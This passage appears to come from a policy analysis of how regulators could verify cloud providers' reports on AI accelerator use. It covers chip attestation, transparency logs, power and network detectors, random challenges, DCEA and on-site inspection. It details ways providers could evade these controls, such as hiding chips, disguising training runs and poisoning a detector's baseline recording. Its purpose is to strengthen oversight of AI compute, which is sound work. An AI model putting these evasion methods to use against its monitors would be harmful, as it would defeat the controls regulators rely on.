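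An invoice for 700 chips would still be unprotected on this interpretation, because the provider needs it to charge Customer C. An encrypted measurement that the provider merely forwards could meet the requirement that the provider not use the data. But it is doubtful that the measurement is sensitive enough to be protected, since the load on a rented chip reveals far less about anyone's life than a record of where they have been. The provider also owns the chip and may be free to report on its own property. American courts would probably accept direct reports of a chip's identity and firmware, but it is harder to predict whether they would accept detailed reports of its utilisation.

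The privacy objection has a good reply, part of which Lu makes. Measurement on the chip could let customers report how much computing they did, and where, without anyone looking at their data. A chip that reported only whether a total had crossed a threshold would give the government less information than the provider's ordinary logs would. Direct reporting can therefore be more or less intrusive than a provider's report, depending on what the chip measures. Lu recognises that a regulator that receives less information can do less with it.

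The First Amendment, which protects people from compelled speech as well as censorship, seems a smaller obstacle. Lu thinks the government could require providers to report plain facts, such as the date and size of a training run, but probably couldn't force them to write tools that decrypt their customers' data. A chip maker ordered to write reporting firmware might object on similar grounds. But Lu's argument relies heavily on providers' public promises of confidentiality, and firmware that sent only a count of operations wouldn't break those promises.

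The Fourth Amendment would not help many of the customers the November export rule is meant to catch. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that it did not protect a foreign citizen's property abroad, and Customer C rents its chips in Malaysia. The Malaysian government is more likely to object, since it may not want data centres on its territory to report to Washington every hour.

### Agreements between rival states

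The case for leaving the provider out is strongest for international agreements. Petrie and Aarne accept that trusted intermediaries such as cloud providers could verify the use of accelerators under domestic regulation, but argue that for a treaty there may be no organisation that every party would trust to look so deeply into its AI work. If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, for example, each would be unlikely to accept the word of the other's cloud providers, such as Microsoft or Alibaba, about data centres in the other country.

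Sending raw evidence directly to the other side's regulator would give each government hourly readings from its rival's laboratories, and neither wants its rival to have them. Both would also have to rely on a root of trust, and China has little reason to accept one that an American company controls. Petrie and Aarne propose checking the evidence next to the chip, on a Guarantee Processor, and sending out only the conclusion. The parties would then need to trust that processor, but it is much simpler than an accelerator, and its designers could publish the design without revealing the chip maker's secrets.

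They suggest several ways to build that trust. Inspectors could pick finished processors at random, scan them and compare them with the published design. Each accelerator could also have three Guarantee Processors from different manufacturers and act on the answer given by at least two, so no single manufacturer could dictate the result. The processors would accept new rules only with the approval of parties named in advance. Each state that monitored production could publish its own list of the devices' public keys, and anyone could check whether the lists agreed. These lists would replace the chip maker's register with one that no single party controls.

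One version of the design also addresses providers that withhold reports. Before accelerators can work together, each Guarantee Processor asks an outside body for permission to exchange data with the others. If the body agrees, it returns the public keys that the processors need to set up encrypted connections. A provider could block the request, but its accelerators would then be unable to form a cluster. A treaty body in this role would learn the size of every cluster before any work began, without needing to see the work itself.

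A treaty could not rely on this soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the mechanisms most important for verifying treaties are also the least developed. It adds that governments can impose hardware requirements most easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, which may no longer be the case by the time the mechanisms are ready. Until then, Petrie and Aarne suggest running verification software inside confidential virtual machines, combined with tamper-evident seals, extra sensors and national intelligence agencies looking for attempts to cheat.

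## Can a regulator use the provider without having to trust it?

A regulator can largely avoid trusting the provider about the chips, but less so about how they are used, and hardly at all about who the customer is. The provider can pass on the evidence and add its own records while others check both. Each check detects a particular kind of misreporting and misses others, so a regulator would have to combine several.

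### The chip's evidence and the provider's statement

The simplest design keeps the chips' evidence separate from the provider's claims. The provider forwards each chip's signed report unchanged, with the regulator's nonce in it. It then signs a document listing each chip's identity, who rented it, for what period and for what purpose. The regulator checks the chip reports against NVIDIA's certificates and treats the provider's document as an ordinary declaration.

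A monthly summary might state only that Customer C had 700 chips. The separate document has to identify all 700, so the regulator would notice if the provider invented chips or listed one chip under two customers. If C really had 800, the provider would have to hide the other 100 by listing them under another customer, listing them as spares or leaving them out. Because the provider has signed the document, investigators who later find C's software on those 100 chips can show which entries were false.

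The provider can still omit chips or list them under the wrong name, but a false report has to include more details that other records could contradict.

### Logs and receipts

A provider might sign one list in March and a different one in June, after it hears of an investigation. An append-only log, where anyone can add entries but nobody can remove them, makes the change visible. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that prove websites' identities. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

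The IETF's SCITT project (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) extends the idea to signed statements of any kind. The provider would send its signed list to a log operator, which would add it to the log and return a receipt. IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2024) defines a receipt as cryptographic proof that the log includes a statement. The design also requires "non-equivocation", meaning that the operator can't show different versions of the log to different readers. IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (2025) reached the last stage of editing in March 2026, according to its document history.

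Receipts can be very small. In a common design, the log operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash represents the whole log. A receipt needs only the hashes used to compute that final hash from one entry. If the provider logs one entry per day for each of 20,000 chips, a thirty-day month has 600,000 entries, and a receipt needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

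Customers would object to a public log of who rents how many chips, so the provider could log only a hash of each entry and give the entry itself to the regulator and the customer. The provider has to add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could recover the entry by hashing every combination of a million company names and 20,000 possible chip counts. A fast graphics card can make those 20 billion guesses in seconds.

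With such a log, the provider can't backdate a statement or replace it unnoticed. If it logs one list for BIS and another for the Malaysian government, both governments can see that two lists exist for the same day. But the provider can still log false entries or leave entries out. Certificate Transparency handles false entries because website owners want to find them. Customer C has no motive to find a false entry that keeps it below a threshold.

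### Sales records and customers' copies

A regulator needs a list from another source to find chips that the provider never registered. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes on enforcement, would have governments collect several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors and compare them with the clusters that companies declare. National authorities would see all the records, while international inspectors might check only samples. If the records show that the provider in the example bought 21,500 accelerators but it has registered only 20,000, it has to account for the other 1,500.

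*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make advanced chips and partly because developers may increasingly spread training across many sites.

But chip makers' records often stop at the first buyer. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain that NVIDIA sells some chips directly and others through distributors or server builders such as Dell and Super Micro. The distributors usually sell to resellers, many of them small firms scattered around the world. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following every chip isn't feasible and that people can forge the documents. They rate document checks as having low effectiveness and think the checks are most useful for confirming that American companies and their subsidiaries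 don't sell directly to prohibited customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests following a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction. Sampling reduces the work but doesn't help when a reseller has kept no records.

Sales records show who bought a chip, and the customer can help show who used it. Suppose the provider must send each customer a signed copy of that customer's entry, including the chip identities, and the customer must sign it or object. If the provider hides 100 of Customer C's chips in Customer B's entry, B receives a list of 6,100 chips but rents only 6,000. B can collect signed reports from the accelerators it rents and identify the 100 chips that don't belong on the list. B has reason to object because the extra chips make it look larger to the regulator.

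The provider would therefore need B's cooperation as well as C's, or it could put the 100 chips among its own 1,300 spares and research machines, where no customer would be affected and complain. A regulator should check the provider's own chips most carefully.

### Power and network measurements

A regulator can check the spares by measuring their electricity use. During training, accelerators calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows the cycle even when its speed changes. The detector needs only a meter outside the operator's control that takes at least two readings a second.

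In simulations, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs that replaced declared inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute observation. Of eight ways to hide the training, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step succeeded. In its strongest form, this concealed the training in up to 73% of observations, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small training experiments, the disguise took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. At those rates, 2,000 hidden chips would do the useful work of about 550 to 1,040.

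In the simulated buildings, one main workload took 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, while in the example Customer A openly trains on 60% of the fleet. A meter at the building's entrance would pick up A's training but could easily miss a smaller run on the spares, so the regulator would need separate meters for B's racks, C's racks and the spare racks. Kimpson and colleagues also note that the detector responds to any work with a similar cycle, and that they had no measurements from a real facility with many GPUs.

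A companion study did measure a real chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200 and trained a program only on the permitted patterns, which were serving a small model and idling. The program then flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is excellent for one GPU, but 20,000 GPUs with the same rate would raise about 55,000 false alarms a day. (A single alarm is too few to estimate a rate, so the true number could be much lower or higher.)

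The provider could also corrupt this method at the outset, because someone has to record the permitted patterns on the provider's machines. Kimpson mixed 18 five-second windows of training into the 340 that set the alarm threshold. The program then completely missed one form of hidden training, which ran on the GPU together with inference, and gave no sign that anything was wrong. So 90 seconds of undeclared work during a half-hour recording could be enough to keep the program from detecting that form of training. The regulator would therefore have to supervise the recording as well as own the meter.

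Network measurements can show which chips work together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes devices, vetted by both sides, that log a random sample of the data passing between racks or servers. Trusted chips could then rerun part of the declared work to check it. Of the measurements discussed here, only network measurements can reveal anything about misattribution. If Customer D rents 1,500 chips under three names and trains one model on all of them, three supposedly unrelated customers will exchange huge amounts of data every second. But if D runs a separate job under each name, the traffic will show no link between them.

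### How nuclear inspectors share equipment

Nuclear inspectors have long worked with companies they can't simply trust. Many nuclear plants are highly automated and already have good instruments, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) doesn't have the budget to duplicate them all. Its agreements with states also require it to use the state's own accounting and avoid unnecessary duplication. So it sometimes shares instruments with the plant's operator, which *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) calls a joint use arrangement.

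The conditions are strict. The instrument stays under seal, and the operator can't open it without the IAEA present, even if it breaks down. The IAEA must approve and install every software update. Before an arrangement begins, somebody must analyse how an operator could defeat the equipment in that use.

Operators often ask why the agency doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that trust would often let an operator alter the equipment or the data, so the agency has to treat the operator, its partner, as a potential adversary. The agency may still use readings from an operator's ordinary instruments, but mainly to check them against other evidence. A compute regulator could use a provider's invoices the same way.

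The IAEA also requires data to be protected before an adversary can change them. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes a device that sits on the cable from an operator's instrument, as close to the sensor as possible. It sends inspectors a protected copy of every byte without interfering with the plant, and its developers have tested it at Springfields, a British nuclear site.

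In a data centre, the equivalent would be to copy the instructions that the scheduler sends to the servers and network switches, as it sends them. These copies would be better evidence than a table that the provider writes at the end of the month, because the service depends on the instructions. If C wants to train one model on 800 chips, the switches have to let all 800 exchange data, even if the invoice shows 700. The provider could still use a false name for the account.

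Under another IAEA rule, inspectors shouldn't share their measurements until the operator has made its declaration. Every instrument has some error, and an operator that knew the readings could adjust its declaration to take advantage of that error. Similarly, a provider should have to log which chips it has assigned to whom before it learns what the power meter showed or which chips the regulator intends to check.

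The comparison has limits. A cloud company updates its software constantly and wouldn't wait for a government technician to install each update on 2,500 servers, so a regulator could realistically seal only a few devices. The data are also more sensitive. Finch and colleagues suggest sharing crane and weight readings from a plant that packs spent fuel for burial, and they doubt that operators would mind, but Customers A and B would object to outsiders learning when they train their models. The IAEA can also weigh a fuel assembly without knowing who owns it, while the November rule depends on who owns the customer.

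### Random challenges

A regulator can let the provider supply the routine evidence and check it by challenging a small number of chips directly. Suppose the provider logs a table every morning that assigns each of its 20,000 registered chips to a customer, the spares or a repair list. Later each day, the regulator picks chips at random and sends each one a nonce.

Suppose that some chips are hidden, meaning that the provider can't or won't let them answer, perhaps because they are now in another country. The chance of picking at least one is:

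1 − (share of chips not hidden)^(number of challenges)

If 10% are hidden, 30 challenges are enough:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

If only 1% are hidden, 30 challenges would find one just 26% of the time, and the regulator needs about 300:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The size of the fleet hardly matters, so the same 30 challenges would work for 200,000 chips. A regulator could also send 30 challenges every month. If 1% of the chips stayed hidden all year, it would have a 97% chance of finding at least one of them within that year.

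A missing answer doesn't prove concealment, because about 400 of the chips are normally out of service. Without a repair list, 300 challenges would reach about six broken chips and three hidden ones, producing about nine missing answers. About one in seven fleets with no hidden chips would have at least that many.

The repair list makes the result much clearer. If a chip that isn't on the list fails to respond, the provider has to explain why it assigned that chip to a customer that morning. To avoid this, the provider would have to put all 200 hidden chips on the list in advance, bringing it to 600. An inspector who asked to see ten of those 600 would have a 98% chance of finding at least one missing or in working order.

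Avellar and Grunewald describe a physical version of the challenge. An exporting government would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. They argue that the burden would be small because data centres already replace chips that fail. The study they cite found that about 0.45% are replaced each year, which would be 90 chips in the example fleet. Thirty return requests a month would add 360 a year, so this method is better suited to occasional checks on suspicious chips.

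Both versions miss any chip that isn't on the list the regulator draws from. Drawing from the chip makers' sales records instead of the provider's register helps, but only with chips that those records can trace to the provider.

No number of challenges can reveal misattribution, because the chips' responses don't include the customer's name. D's 1,500 chips would all respond correctly whether the provider's table listed one customer or three.

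### Data Center Execution Assurance

A challenged server can also cheat by relaying another machine's answer. Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to prevent this. It combines evidence from the processor's maker with evidence from the TPM that the provider has certified, so that a verifier can tell that both came from one machine in a known data centre. On a bare-metal server with an Intel processor, it works as follows:

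1. As the server starts, Intel's technology measures the hypervisor, the virtual TPM and a small attestation program, and records the results in the server's physical TPM. The provider has issued a certificate for that TPM, which vouches that it is in the provider's data centre.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved software. The physical TPM signs a hash of this key.
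3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the same key into the report that the processor signs.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives the processor's report and a signed statement from the virtual TPM. It follows one chain of certificates to Intel and the other to the provider. It then checks that both documents refer to the same key and agree on what software started.

If the server relays the TPM's part of the answer from another machine, that machine signs with a different key, and the hash in the processor's report doesn't match. Two servers with the same software produce the same software measurements, so the measurements alone would not reveal the relay, and identifying the machine depends on the provider's certificate.

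Rezabek and colleagues also prove formally that an observer couldn't distinguish their protocol, running on ordinary hardware, from an ideal processor that can truthfully report that it is in the cloud. This holds even if an attacker controls all the software on the host. The proof assumes that Intel is honest, that the provider's certificates are accurate and that nobody physically tampers with the machine. It therefore shows that the workload is where the certificate places it, without verifying the certificate itself.

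Rezabek and colleagues ran their prototype on Google Cloud, the only one of the five providers they surveyed that fully supported both ordinary confidential virtual machines and the bare-metal version. In tests of 500 runs each, a virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to produce its statement, the processor's report took 0.05 seconds on Google's service, and the comparison took about 0.2 seconds. They put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds. On bare-metal machines, a physical TPM took 0.55 seconds and the processor's report took 1.1 seconds, which would bring the total to nearly 1.9 seconds. Either delay would be negligible for an hourly check. The prototype covers only the server's processor, so a regulator would still have to link the accelerators to it.

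The design is weaker on an ordinary cloud server, where the provider runs the virtual TPM and issues its certificate. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that the result then depends on the provider's integrity, but consider this "economically rational" because the provider has a reputation to protect.

Reputation is a weak safeguard when the provider itself is under suspicion, since nobody is likely to catch a provider that tampers with a machine inside its own locked building. The provider may not even have to tamper, because it could issue a valid certificate for the TPM of a server it has secretly installed in another country, and every step of the protocol would succeed. A small provider already facing a criminal investigation also has less reputation to protect than Google does.

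The best remedy is for someone other than the provider to issue the certificate. Rezabek and colleagues mention that a trusted authority could vouch for machines outside the cloud if the machines had tamper-evident enclosures and records of any intrusion. A regulator's inspector could do the same inside a cloud data centre by certifying each server's TPM and sealing its case. The regulator would then rely on the inspector and the seal, rather than the provider's reputation, to establish the server's location.

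### When a cloud company is neutral

Outsiders also have to trust the providers' closed software. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way for a company to prove things about its software without showing anyone the source code. One program, running in protected memory, compiles the source code and signs a statement that links it to the finished software. Another program audits the same code and signs the results. A verifier checks that both statements concern the same code and that the server is running the resulting software. The compiling and auditing programs have to be open to inspection.

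A provider could use this to show that its closed scheduling software writes every assignment to the log, if someone can devise a reliable test for that. The prototype only runs a security scanner on a Python script and produces a signed result. Imamura also warns that a developer could run many audits and present only the favourable ones. A regulator should therefore specify which audits it wants to see.

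Because physical attacks are cheap, whoever hosts these programs shouldn't stand to gain from cheating. Imamura calls cloud companies "natural candidates" because they tightly control access to their buildings and often keep the locations secret. But he says the company must be a neutral third party with no incentive to attack either side.

Amazon would meet this condition if a small software firm wanted to prove to a hospital that its program doesn't leak patient data, since Amazon gains nothing from a false result. The condition is harder to meet in compute reporting:

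| What the host runs | Is the host neutral? |
|---|---|
| Google audits a neocloud's reporting software | Mostly, but Google competes with the neocloud and would have physical access to the machines that process its source code |
| A neocloud audits its own reporting software | No, because it wants to pass |
| Microsoft measures a training run by OpenAI | No, because it owns part of OpenAI |
| A provider certifies the location of its own servers | No, if the regulator suspects that it moved them |

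DCEA relies on the same kind of neutrality, since Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party. The data centre is no longer disinterested when the regulator is asking about the provider or one of its paying customers.

A regulator could avoid relying on a single host. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for testing AI models, with results published in a transparency log. In the prototype, Amazon both makes the protection technology and hosts the machines, so users have to trust it in both roles. The paper suggests running the same test on several companies' hardware and letting each party decide later which result to believe. An operator that wanted a false result would then have to corrupt every platform, but a failure in even one would expose the private code or model.

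### Full collusion and on-site inspection

Suppose that D's parent company is in Shenzhen, that D and the provider agree to hide this, and that D runs a separate job under each of its three names. They can satisfy every design without forging a signature:

| Check | What the provider and D do |
|---|---|
| The provider's signed statement | Sign the three false names |
| Append-only log | Log the false entries on time |
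| Sales records | Register every chip |
| Customer's copy | Have each of the three companies sign its own entry |
| Power and network measurements | Do only the kind of work they declared, with no traffic between the three |
| Random challenges | Let every chip answer |
| DCEA | Use certified servers in the declared building |

The only false information is about who controls the three companies, and everyone the regulator would normally ask is in on the lie.

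On-site inspection helps because the provider and D can't prepare for everything an inspector might look at. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) would have inspectors check chip identifiers, activity logs and records of large training runs. Inspectors could also follow the network cables, test chips on the repair list and copy the scheduler's database without warning. A technician who wasn't part of the scheme might mention that the same person always calls about all three accounts. Avellar and Grunewald list audits of the computing capacity cloud companies supply to customers as a new mechanism of medium effectiveness. Auditors would be harder to fool if they could compare the records with the machines.

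Providers can deceive inspectors too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. It alleges that the conspirators shipped servers illegally to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that equipment works, and say that a signed report from a powered-on chip is stronger confirmation than a serial number. Inspections reveal things that attestation can't, but they are more reliable when attestation is part of them.

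Inspectors also need to know which buildings to visit. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on facilities that states had declared, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s. It now uses a much wider range of information about each country. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, so Avellar and Grunewald would save its visits for high-risk exports and for cases where cheaper checks have found something odd.

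Even a thorough inspection might not expose D. If its three clusters are separate and each company has its own staff and bank account, the inspector would see what look like three ordinary tenants. The government would need foreign company records, payment data or an informant to connect them to Shenzhen.
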